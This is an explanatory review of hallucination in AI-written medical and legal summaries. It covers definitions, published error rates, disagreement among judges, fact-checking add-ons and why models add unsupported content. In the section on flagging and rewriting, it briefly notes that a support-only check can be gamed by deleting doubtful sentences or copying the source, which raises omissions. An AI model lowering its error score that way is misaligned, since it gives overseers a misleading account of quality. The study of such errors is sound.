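# Hallucination in AI summaries of medical and legal documents, and whether fact-checking add-ons reduce it

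## What counts as a hallucination in a summary?

In automatic summarisation, a computer program produces a shorter version of a text, called the source document. A hallucination, or unsupported claim, is a statement in the summary that the source document contradicts or does not support. In medicine, these programs turn recorded consultations into clinical notes and long hospital records into discharge summaries. In law, they condense judgments, statutes and regulations.

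An extractive summariser has little opportunity to make this error because it copies sentences from the source. It can still mislead by taking a sentence out of context. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists this distinction among the questions to ask about an ambient scribe, a product that records a consultation and drafts documents from it.

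Most abstractive summarisers today are large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment, given the document and the summary so far, and picks a likely one. This procedure does not tie any word of the summary to a particular line of the source.

The probabilities come from training, usually in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts hidden or upcoming words in a vast quantity of general text, and the training procedure adjusts its numerical weights until it predicts them well. The model learns grammar and many facts this way. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the target task, which for summarisation means documents paired with reference summaries written by human experts. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality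 in Abstractive Summarization*, included two summarisers trained on about 204,000 BBC news articles with journalists' one-sentence summaries. One started from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on general text. Many newer systems skip fine-tuning. For instance, Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, prompt a ready-made model to summarise hospital notes without further training.

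### Faithful to the document, true in the world

The usual terms for these errors come from Maynez and colleagues. A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source and factual if it agrees with the world. An intrinsic error misstates something in the source, and an extrinsic error adds something that is not there. One article in their study concerned Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A summariser that wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" made an intrinsic error, because it wrongly combined a man and an office that were both in the article. Another wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", an extrinsic error, because the name "Nigel" does not appear in the article. Under their definition, paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document are not errors.

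An invented clinical note of four lines shows how the terms apply:

- 62-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, here for routine review.
- Takes metformin 500 mg twice a day.
- No known drug allergies.
- Repeat HbA1c (a blood test for long-term glucose) in three months.

Suppose that the patient has never smoked, and that a summariser produces these four sentences.

| Summary sentence | Against the note | Against the world | Kind of claim |
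|---|---|---|---|
| She is a 62-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. | Supported | True | Faithful and factual |
| She takes metformin once a day. | Contradicted | False | Intrinsic error |
| She gave up smoking last year. | Absent | False | Extrinsic error, false |
| Long-term use of metformin can lower vitamin B12. | Absent | True | Extrinsic error, true |

The summary also leaves out the line about allergies. This is an omission, meaning that relevant content in the source is missing from the summary, and no check of the summary's sentences would find it. A summary can also be faithful to its source but factually wrong, the reverse of the fourth sentence. This would happen if the clinic mistyped the dose and the summary repeated the error.

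Checkers usually split a summary into atomic claims, which are short statements that each assert one fact and can be judged separately. The first sentence in the table contains three (age, sex and diagnosis). The checker then tests whether the source entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true whenever the source is. Natural language inference (NLI) models are trained to estimate whether one text entails another.

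Some people defend the fourth sentence, though nobody defends the second or third. A summariser can look dangerous or competent depending on whether a study counts sentences like the fourth as hallucinations.

### Experts add things too

Maynez and colleagues found "no consensus in the research community" on whether a summary may contain true additions, but they favoured allowing them. Good human summaries draw on background knowledge. The BBC journalist who summarised the Goldsmith article added that the election was in 2016, a harmless detail that the article lacks. When trained annotators compared 500 of the BBC's own summaries with the articles, they marked unsupported material in 77%. But over 90% of the extrinsic additions made by models in 2020 were false, so allowing true additions excused very few of them.

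Lawyers have a stronger reason than journalists to go beyond the text. Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025), in *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, counted the laws, organisations, places and people that legal experts had named in two sets of reference summaries. EUR-Lex-Sum covers acts of the European Union, and Légibase is a private collection of French legal documents for local authorities. They report that 66% of the named entities in the EUR-Lex-Sum summaries and 68% of those in the Légibase summaries were absent from the documents being summarised. The totals in their table give 62% for EUR-Lex-Sum, which is still a majority.

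Their example is EU regulation 2019/980 of March 2019, which covers the prospectus a company publishes when it offers securities to the public. The experts' summary names three acts that the regulation does not mention. One is a companion regulation, 2019/979, and the other two, 2020/1273 and 2020/1272, date from the following year and amend and correct the two 2019 regulations. Anyone who wants to know the law in force needs these amendments. A machine-written summary of the same regulation also named the genuine amendment 2020/1273, but it gave the number of a repealed act as 809/1273, where the document has 809/2004. Both numbers look equally official to a reader who doesn't have the document at hand.

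The count covers only names, so it does not measure how many of the experts' sentences go beyond the source. Bendahman and colleagues also treat the additions as true because experts made them, without checking each one. Still, the finding undermines the field's habit of scoring a summariser on both its resemblance to an expert's summary and its faithfulness to the source, because the two scores conflict on these collections. Bendahman and colleagues prioritised resemblance and trained a summariser to make the kind of additions that experts make.

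### Clinical inference

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) makes the most forceful recent argument for a looser definition. It concerns SOAP notes, a standard format for clinical notes with four parts: the patient's account (Subjective), the examination (Objective), the diagnosis (Assessment) and what happens next (Plan). The paper argues that writing such a note involves interpretation, so checking it word by word against the transcript will count good medicine as error. Its authors work at Augnito, which sells an AI medical scribe, as shown by the press release *NHS-Ready AI Medical Scribe* in Journal of Cyber Policy. The company benefits from a definition that lowers the error count, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is right.

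Vachhani and colleagues give the example of a patient who has had burning stomach pain for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers, but never says "peptic ulcer disease". The AI-written note lists that diagnosis. The researchers argue that a competent clinician would have written it down too.

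To measure how much the definition of hallucination matters, the researchers generated notes from 100 consultations and had them assessed by an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to decide whether a claim is supported. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% when the judge was told to accept only what the transcript states explicitly. It was 9.1% when the judge could accept paraphrase and reasonable medical inference, and could consult medical reference material. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

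Some of that gap comes from paraphrase rather than inference. The strict judge also rejected "emesis" where the patient had spoken of vomiting, and "lisinopril" where the patient had said Zestril, a brand name for the same drug. Maynez and colleagues' definition allows such paraphrases, and rejecting them is poor checking under almost any definition. The second judge's average was close to the humans' average, but the two could have flagged different claims.

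The harder problem is deciding where permissible inference stops. Vachhani and colleagues sort claims into tiers, accepting "inference" but not "speculated overreach", such as a family history of diabetes that nobody mentioned. They say the judge must always flag a test that nobody mentioned in the consultation. Yet they also object to the strict judge flagging an HbA1c order for a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes, because guidelines support the order. These positions contradict each other when applied to the same blood test. Their sample note also describes a 54-year-old patient with a "15 pack-year" smoking history. The printed transcript gives no age, and it records fifteen years of smoking but not the number of packs a day, so the pack-year figure depends on an assumption of one pack a day.

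### The summary as a record

The argument for counting a medically sound statement as a hallucination is that it can still misreport what happened in the consultation. A doctor who opens a colleague's note wants to know what the patient reported and what the colleague concluded. "Assessment: peptic ulcer disease" implies that a clinician made that diagnosis, but in the sample transcript none did. The same note proposes a referral to a gastroenterologist if symptoms persist, which is standard advice, but the doctor did not give it.

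Evaluators in Ontario took the record view when they tested AI scribes that the province was considering for its doctors. According to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026), the fabrications included therapy referrals and blood tests that nobody had mentioned in the recording. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* gives another example, the finding "no masses found" when masses had never been discussed. A looser rule would tend to accept that phrase as a routine normal finding, but a later doctor could rely on it as proof that someone had looked. The tests took place before the province recommended 20 products in 2024 (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). Officials also use the word "hallucination" more narrowly than researchers do. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in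 the Ontario Government* (2026) lists incorrect information, hallucinations and incomplete information as separate faults, which seems to reserve "hallucination" for additions.

NHS England also leans towards the stricter definition on diagnosis. Its guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, asks suppliers for guardrails that minimise the risk of users instructing a scribe to suggest diagnoses, especially where the product is not registered as a medical device. But the guidance also provides the best argument for the looser definition, because it requires staff to check a scribe's notes before adding anything to the patient's record. If the doctor reads "peptic ulcer disease", agrees and signs, the diagnosis becomes the doctor's own. The strength of this argument depends on how carefully the doctor reads the note.

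Piya and Beheshti use a stricter standard than most. Their checking prompt accepts a statement only if the document makes it explicitly and unambiguously, and rejects anything that requires inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge. One of their examples shows why such a rule might be useful. The source describes a patient who was in good health "until 10 days ago", with a mass in the head, an enlarged lymph node and pathology results still pending. The summary described a 10-year-old boy with a benign tumour and a lymph node showing that cancer had spread. A model allowed to make reasonable inferences will sometimes make unsupported ones like these, which read as smoothly as sound ones.

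*Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) separates "impactful" hallucinations, which worsen a device's performance, from "benign" ones, which have no significant effect. It adds that a benign hallucination may become impactful if someone later uses the information in a decision about care. Medical records exist for later use, so it is hard to tell on the day a note is written which additions are harmless enough to excuse.

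A cleaner solution is for every study to state the standard it uses. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, define hallucination relative to a reference world *W*, which is whatever the evaluator takes as the truth, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For summarisation, *W* is normally the source document, and *P* does not let outside knowledge override it. The sentence about vitamin B12 is true if *W* includes pharmacology but unknown if *W* is only the four-line note, and under this definition an unknown claim is not automatically a hallucination. The definition is therefore less strict about additions than the ordinary notion of an unsupported claim.

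Studies of medical and legal summaries define hallucination in at least five ways. *CuraView* (2026), a system for checking discharge summaries, has one of the narrower definitions. It targets statements that contradict the patient's record.

| A claim passes if | Who draws the line there |
|---|---|
| The source states it explicitly | Piya and Beheshti |
| A reader can infer it from the source | Maynez and colleagues, in their definition |
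| A clinician would reasonably infer it | Vachhani and colleagues |
| It is true, whatever the source contains | Maynez and colleagues, in what they would tolerate; Bendahman and colleagues |
| The record does not contradict it | *CuraView* |

Hallucination rates from different rows are not comparable. For a note going into a patient's record, the second row seems the most defensible default. It does not count the paraphrases that inflated Augnito's strict count, but it still flags a diagnosis that depends on medical knowledge from outside the consultation, so the doctor can decide whether to adopt it.

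### Legal warrant

A legal summary can pass even the strictest of these tests and still mislead its reader about the law. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose treating legal hallucination as a failure of warrant, meaning that the legal authority behind a claim does not justify it in the circumstances. In their example, a person who has lost a federal case in the United States against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer of "30 days" that cites the first rule relies on a real and relevant source but is wrong for this person.

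They define warrant as a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. A claim has warrant when five conditions hold: the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on the date in question, and has the legal status the answer gives it. An invented case fails the first condition, and a dissenting opinion presented as binding law fails the last. The test applies only to consequential claims, those whose truth or falsity could plausibly change what the user does or how they judge their risk.

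Taranukhin and Shwartz focus mainly on question-answering systems, and they accept that summarising a document may need lighter records than advising on a deadline. Two of their conditions still apply to summaries. A summary of Rule 4(a)(1)(A) alone can be entirely faithful and still mislead the veteran, because the exception is in the next paragraph of the rule. A summary of the prospectus regulation that keeps strictly to the March 2019 text is out of date for anyone reading after the 2020 amendments, and the EU's experts were filling that gap. The warrant view therefore supports additions to legal summaries, provided each one rests on a real and applicable authority. The evidence for this view is thin so far. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 answers by hand to six prompts and labelled 42 claim-authority pairs, which is enough to show that the labels work but not how often real systems fail.

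### Flagging, rewriting and retrieval

A fact-checking add-on is a component outside the summarising model that checks the model's output. Some add-ons only flag doubtful sentences for a person to deal with. They use a detector, a program that checks whether a given text supports a summary or a claim. Other add-ons go on to rewrite or delete the doubtful sentences.

Retrieval means searching a collection for relevant passages and giving them to the summariser before it writes, or to the detector while it checks. Vachhani and colleagues' second judge used entries from standard medical vocabularies while checking. Retrieval also broadens what can count as support for a claim. If a search finds the 2020 amendment and the summary mentions it, the retrieved text supports the claim but the source document does not, so a study of retrieval has to specify which of the two it checked against.

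A tool can detect unsupported claims without reducing their number. Precision is the share of a detector's flagged claims that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Suppose a batch of summaries contains 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and a detector flags 12 claims, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 67% and its recall is 80%, but the summaries still contain all 10 unsupported claims. If a rewriting step then fixes 6 of the 8 correctly flagged claims but introduces one new error while rewriting the 4 claims flagged by mistake, 5 unsupported claims remain. That number cannot be predicted from the detector's scores alone because it also depends on the rewriting step.

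An add-on can also lower the count of unsupported claims by deleting every doubtful sentence, but this may raise the count of omissions. Maynez and colleagues noted that a test that checks only for support is easy to game, because a document always entails a summary that just copies its first sentence.

An example from Piya and Beheshti shows both difficulties in one note. Their system flags unsupported passages in one stage and rewrites them in the next. For a patient with severe depression and chronic nausea, the first draft mentioned a history of car accidents and a Dr. Stern, neither of which is in the note. The rewriting stage removed both, and the hallucination score fell from 4.2 to 1.8 on a scale where 1 is best. The corrected summary still describes his behaviour as cooperative and his thinking as "linear and goal-directed". Neither description appears in the note as printed, although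 Piya and Beheshti kept the note concise for presentation. The note also records that the nausea had led him to suicidal thoughts the previous night, with a plan to poison himself with carbon monoxide, but both the draft and the corrected summary omit this.

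## How often do medical and legal summaries contain unsupported claims?

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. Most of that spread comes from how researchers count. The 1.47% is a share of sentences, while other studies count whole summaries or atomic claims. Researchers also define hallucination differently, test different models on different kinds of text, and use different judges.

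The source of the 1.47% to 61.6% range is doubtful. Khoruzhaya and colleagues credit it to *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a 2025 review of 30 studies by Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues. But the review's literature search ended in June 2024, and the paper behind the 1.47% appeared in May 2025. Khoruzhaya and colleagues do not name the study behind the 61.6%. At least one reported rate is higher, as 64% of the emergency department summaries written by an older OpenAI model contained hallucinations.

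### Where the 1.47% comes from

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments in which a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from consultation transcripts. Each experiment used 25 transcripts, for a total of 450 pairs of transcript and note. Most of the transcripts came from PriMock, a public collection of mock primary care consultations. The researchers changed the prompt or the workflow between experiments.

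Fifty doctors checked the notes against their transcripts, with two doctors assigned to each note. They marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of those (44%) were major.

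| Type of hallucination | What the model did | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Stated something with no evidence in the transcript | 82 (43%) |
| Negation | Denied a clinically relevant fact | 56 (29%) |
| Contextual | Mixed up topics that were unrelated in the consultation | 33 (17%) |
| Causality | Supplied a cause that the transcript did not support | 20 (10%) |

Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These percentages match whole numbers of sentences only if they are shares of all 191 hallucinations. If so, about 40 of the 84 major hallucinations were in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients. Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about negations, which contradicted what the doctor and patient had said and appeared mostly in the plan.

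They also found that the notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions were major. They stress that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), but the notes still had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which has its own product for writing clinical notes, and the first two experiments used prompts from that product. Senior clinicians at the company, not outside reviewers, made the final decisions on disputed sentences. None of this shows that the count is wrong.

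The 1.47% is also an average over very different set-ups, so no single system had that error rate. In one experiment, clinicians wrote the notes, which had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's. In another, the model had to repair a deliberately bad note. A third, in which the model listed facts from the transcript before writing, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. One of the best set-ups produced three in 25 notes.

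### From sentences to notes

A doctor signs a whole note, so the chance that a note contains any error matters more in practice than the rate per sentence. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged about 29 sentences (12,999 divided by 450). If each sentence has a probability *p* of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the probability that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is

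1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.0147 and *n* = 29, this comes to about 35% of notes. For major hallucinations alone, *p* is 0.0065, which gives about 17%.

However, errors are rarely independent. A model that misreads a drug name may repeat the mistake three sentences later, and some consultations are harder to summarise than others. For a fixed number of errors, the more they cluster, the fewer notes they affect. The fact-listing experiment alone produced 54 of the 191 errors. Giving that experiment its own, higher error rate and the other 17 a shared, lower one reduces the expected share of notes with an error from 35% to about 31%. More clustering would reduce it further. If no note contained more than one error, the share would be 42%.

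Even the lowest rate in the literature could mean that roughly three in ten notes contain an error.

### Emergency departments

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 summarise the doctor's notes from 100 random visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. The prompt told the models to add nothing that was not in the note. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed each summary, and the unit of counting was the whole summary.

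The residents found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and 64% of GPT-3.5's. With only 100 summaries, the margin of error on the 42% is about ten percentage points either way. The 42% is nearly thirty times Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%, mostly because it is a share of summaries rather than of sentences. GPT-4's summaries contained 48 hallucinations in total, and the median summary had 235 words. At around 15 words a sentence, that would be about 16 sentences per summary and a hallucination in about 3% of sentences, roughly twice Asgari and colleagues' rate.

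Some of the remaining errors are an artefact of the research data. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes before the study, and in 15 of the 48 cases GPT-4 filled in one of the resulting blanks. One of these was the most dangerous hallucination in the study, a statement that a patient's vertigo was "likely due to a stroke" when the diagnosis was migraine. A summariser in a working hospital would see the full note. Without those 15 errors, the share of summaries with a hallucination would be between 27% and 42%, depending on how many of those summaries also had other hallucinations.

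Most of the other hallucinations were about what should happen after the visit. GPT-4 invented outpatient appointments 11 times, including follow-up with rheumatology and neurology for a patient whose note mentioned neither. In seven cases it added warnings about when to return to the emergency department. Doctors often give such advice, so these additions are plausible and hard to spot. On a harm scale from 0 to 7, the hallucinations averaged 0.42 and the omissions 0.67.

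Williams and colleagues counted an error as a hallucination only if the summary added information that wasn't in the note. If the note contained the correct information and the summary got it wrong, they called the error an inaccuracy. Inaccuracies appeared in 10% of GPT-4's summaries and 36% of GPT-3.5's. Counting both kinds of error as unsupported claims would put the rate between 42% and 52% for GPT-4 and between 64% and 90% for GPT-3.5.

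Studies can classify the same error differently. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians noticed 11 errors in the AI-written summaries but labelled only one a hallucination. That summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to "worsening control". According to the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Asgari and colleagues would presumably have classed this as a causality hallucination, but under Williams and colleagues' rule it would be an inaccuracy because the real reason was in the record.

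### Stroke reports

In a mechanical thrombectomy, a specialist removes a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. The report on the procedure ends with an "impression", a short summary of which vessel the specialist reopened, on which side, and how well blood flow returned. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write the impression from the rest of the report. They fine-tuned the models on 1,900 German reports from the Charité hospital in Berlin and tested them on another 100.

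A radiology resident checked the summaries from the four best models and consulted a neuroradiologist about discrepancies. Between 23% and 25% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side and 31% the wrong vessel. These are small errors in wording, such as "left" for "right", but they affect the summary's main facts.

Here too, the headline figure depends on what the researchers counted. They scored the accuracy of the named vessel separately from hallucinations. Of 100 summaries by a version of Mistral 7B, 32 had the vessel wrong or only partly right, but the researchers recorded hallucinations in only 23. Some faulty vessel names must therefore not have counted as hallucinations.

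The rate is lower than GPT-4's 42% in San Francisco, but this doesn't mean the small models are more reliable. An impression is much shorter than a 235-word emergency summary, so it has less room for errors. The small models also learned from 1,900 examples of the exact task, while GPT-4 had none.

### A more recent model

GPT-4 and the models that Eminovic and colleagues used date from 2024 or earlier. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 hospital physicians at Stanford Health Care spent ten weeks testing MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays using a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. Stanford University (2026) reported that in feedback on 100 summaries, physicians found hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%.

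Some of the difference between 42% and 2% is probably a real improvement, but the 2% is the error rate after a fact-checking step, not the raw error rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to epocrates, MedAgentBrief drafted each summary, refined it and checked it for hallucinations before any doctor saw it. Without a comparison group that skipped the check, we can't tell how much of the low rate is due to the model and how much to the check. The feedback also came from doctors using the drafts in their work, who may have looked for errors less thoroughly than reviewers paid to examine every sentence.

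If the inaccuracies behind the 20% figure were statements that the record contradicts, they are unsupported claims by the ordinary definition, and the overall rate would be at least 20%. The one summary that a physician thought likely to cause moderate harm correctly reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and that the oral drug was a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later judged that the summary posed no risk.

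Neither this pilot nor the San Francisco, Berlin and Tortus AI studies tested a model released in 2026, so their rates are a poor guide to the newest models.

### Counting single claims

Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, used the smallest unit, a claim stating a single fact. They had two models from 2024, the general-purpose Llama 3.3 and the medical Med42, generate discharge summaries for 200 admissions in MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. A third model split each summary into these claims and judged whether the patient's earlier notes supported each one.

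It found no support for 34.6% of Llama's claims and 36.5% of Med42's, or about 18 and 22 claims per summary, respectively. At those rates, nearly every summary would probably contain at least one unsupported claim, so counting such summaries would not show which model was better.

Dua and colleagues then ran the same check on the discharge summaries that physicians had written for these patients, and found that 81.2% of the claims, or about 136 per summary, lacked support. Physicians know things that the earlier notes do not contain, such as a medication decision made that morning or what the patient said at the bedside, so this result does not show that they hallucinate more than twice as often as Llama. The EU's legal experts similarly drew on outside knowledge when they named later amendments in their summaries.

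The test was also strict, since the judge could not accept a claim just because it was clinically plausible. When the notes were too long to check at once, a single portion of them had to support the whole claim, so a correct claim that combined facts from two distant notes could fail. The figures for the two models are therefore better read as the share of claims that a checker with only these notes would question.

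### Who marks the errors

Human judges also disagree, so their ratings do not establish how often summaries contain unsupported claims. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise 31 phone calls in which doctors arranged to transfer a patient with a suspected heart attack. Two resident doctors from a group of seven listened to each call and rated its summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including freedom from hallucination.

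The raters' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, averaged 0.19 across all eight qualities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This probably understates how similar the ratings were. Most scores were near the top of the rating scale, which tends to lower kappa, and 62% of the paired ratings matched exactly. Even so, one strict rater gave the lower average score in four of the five most disputed summaries. A study with more raters like that one would report a higher hallucination rate.

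Much of the difficulty came from clinical inference. GPT-4o listed hepatic encephalopathy, confusion caused by liver failure, for a patient whose doctor had mentioned only cirrhosis and an altered mental state. Raters marked this as a hallucination because nobody had said it on the call, although Wrenn and colleagues considered such inferences clinically reasonable. The two LLM judges in *Beyond Literal Summarization* also rated this kind of inference differently from each other. The doctors rating the calls also noticed plain fabrications. Several times, a summary listed a drug as given when the doctor had only considered giving it.

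The time judges spend may matter as much as their standards. The clinical AI company Mendel and the University of Massachusetts Amherst studied GPT-4o and Llama 3 summaries of patients' medical records. A trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena, and MDedge reported that almost every summary contained at least one type of hallucination. Asgari and colleagues paid their doctors £5 a note, which would be little more than £3 an hour at Mendel's pace, so the doctors presumably worked much faster. They had a shorter source to read, and software that highlighted the closest matching sentences in the transcript. Still, some of the difference between 1.47% of sentences and "almost every summary" could come from how thoroughly people checked.

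Few published studies give readers enough information to judge how often summaries contain unsupported claims. Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed 30 studies, 20 of which used human evaluation. Of those 20, only four reported how closely their raters agreed, and ten rated 50 documents or fewer.

| Study | Text | Share with a hallucination | Unit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Consultation notes | 1.47% | Sentence | Two doctors per note |
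| *Beyond Literal Summarization* | Consultation notes | 9.1%, 10.4% or 35.2% | Claim | Lenient LLM, humans, strict LLM |
| Dua and colleagues | Discharge summaries | 34.6% and 36.5% | Claim | LLM |
| Stanford University | Hospital stay summaries, after an automatic check | 2%, with inaccuracies in a further count of 20% | Summary | Physicians using the tool |
| Eminovic and colleagues | Stroke procedure reports | 23% to 25% | Summary | One resident, with a specialist consulted |
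| Williams and colleagues | Emergency department summaries | 42% and 64% | Summary | Two residents per summary |

### Is specialised text worse than news?

Models may plausibly make more errors when summarizing medical and legal documents than everyday prose, because the vocabulary is harder and appears less often in their training data. Testing this requires a single study that uses the same models, prompt and unit of counting for each kind of text, since rates from separate studies can't be compared for the reasons above.

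*Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compared AI summaries of 50 randomly chosen documents from each of three domains: news articles, biomedical research articles from the PubMed database, and bills from US legislatures. GPT-3.5 and Google's Flan-T5-XL summarised each document from a one-line prompt, without fine-tuning. Two experts per domain (doctors for the medical summaries, attorneys for the legal ones and linguists for the news) then marked every summary sentence containing information that was neither in the document nor easy to infer from it. In a second round, the experts sorted the errors into types.

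Contrary to expectation, both Flan-T5-XL and GPT-3.5 produced a higher share of sentences inconsistent with the source in news summaries than in medical or legal ones. Flan-T5-XL made more errors overall. News summaries had more extrinsic errors (information not found in the source), while errors in medical and legal summaries more often came from misunderstanding the source.

Ramprasad and colleagues offer two explanations for the low error rate in medical summaries. One is that these summaries copied more from their source documents, which left less room to invent. They shared more three-word sequences with their sources than summaries of news or bills did. However, the correlation between copying and fewer errors was only 0.16 for medical articles, compared with 0.38 for bills and 0.61 for news. The medical summaries had so few errors, though, that a correlation would have been hard to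 detect. Copying also does not explain why summaries of bills had fewer errors than summaries of news, since copying levels in those two domains were similar.

The other explanation is that the models had learned less about the specialised topics in training, and so had less outside information to add. To test this, the researchers gave each model only a document's title, asked for an overview of the topic, and compared the result with the real document. The overlap was greatest for news. A separate search of training data by title gave a similar result. This fits the larger number of extrinsic errors in news, but the researchers present the explanation as speculation, and a comparison of three domains can only be suggestive. The explanation also may not apply to patient records. A model has learned nothing about a particular emergency patient but a good deal about emergency care, and GPT-4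 used that kind of general knowledge when it invented follow-up appointments in San Francisco.

The choice of experts is another possible cause. Linguists and proofreaders, whose work is checking wording, marked the news summaries. Doctors and attorneys may accept a statement because they know it follows from the text. Each domain had its own pair of experts, so the study cannot separate differences between the summaries from differences between the experts. The two attorneys also agreed less often than the other pairs about whether a summary contained an error (72%, against 80% for news and 85% for medicine).

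The documents were short because the models could take in only 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments). About 22,000 news articles and 3,000 bills fit within that limit, but only about 200 of the medical articles did, so the medical sample came from unusually short papers. A hospital record or court judgment can be many times longer. Both models are well out of date, and the study used only one prompt.

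The study gives good reason to doubt that specialised vocabulary alone makes summaries less faithful, but it does not show that medical and legal summaries are safe. It also leaves open how often legal summaries contain unsupported claims. Ramprasad and colleagues plot the error rates on a chart without giving exact figures in the text, and a short bill is much easier to summarise than a judgment, where the summariser must separate the court's reasoning from the arguments it rejected.

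## Why do summarisers add content the document does not contain?

The document in the model's prompt and the patterns the model learned in training both influence each word of a machine-written summary. Unsupported claims can arise when a learned pattern outweighs the document, or when the document contains so many similar details that the model uses the wrong one. Training can also directly reward additions. Researchers have tested some of these causes in experiments and inferred others from a few striking errors.

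### When expectation outweighs the document

In symbols, the probability that the model computes for each possible next word is

*p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>, *x*)

Here *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the word at position *t*, *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is everything the model has written so far, and *x* is the source document and the instruction to summarise it. The vertical bar means "given". The document only shifts the probabilities that the model learned in training, and the shift may be too small to keep out content the document does not contain.

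Suppose a note records that a patient takes metformin 500 mg once a day, but most of the notes in the model's training data had "twice a day". The model has written "She takes metformin 500 mg" and is choosing the next word. Without the note, it would give "twice" a probability of 90%, "once" 8% and all other words 2%. Suppose the note makes "once" eight times as likely relative to the other words. The weights become 90 for "twice", 64 for "once" and 2 for the rest. Dividing each by their total of 156 gives probabilities of about 58%, 41% and 1%.

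| Next word | Without the note | With the note | With the note's influence strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "once" (correct) | 8% | 41% | 66% |
| "twice" | 90% | 58% | 33% |
| Anything else | 2% | 1% | 1% |

The note raises the probability of the correct word fivefold, but "twice" is still more likely. These numbers are invented, and a clear statement in the source usually makes the correct word much more likely than the alternatives. One error can also lead to others, because a wrong word becomes part of *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> in the formula, and every later word depends on it.

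The last column of the table uses context-aware decoding, a method from Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*. The model predicts each word both with and without the document, and the method then favours words that the document made more likely:

*p*<sub>new</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub>) ∝ *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>, *x*) × [*p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>, *x*) / *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>)]<sup>α</sup>

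Both predictions include the instruction, but only one includes the document. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In the metformin example, α = 0.5 increases the note's factor from 8 to 8^1.5, or about 22.6, which is enough to make "once" more likely than "twice".

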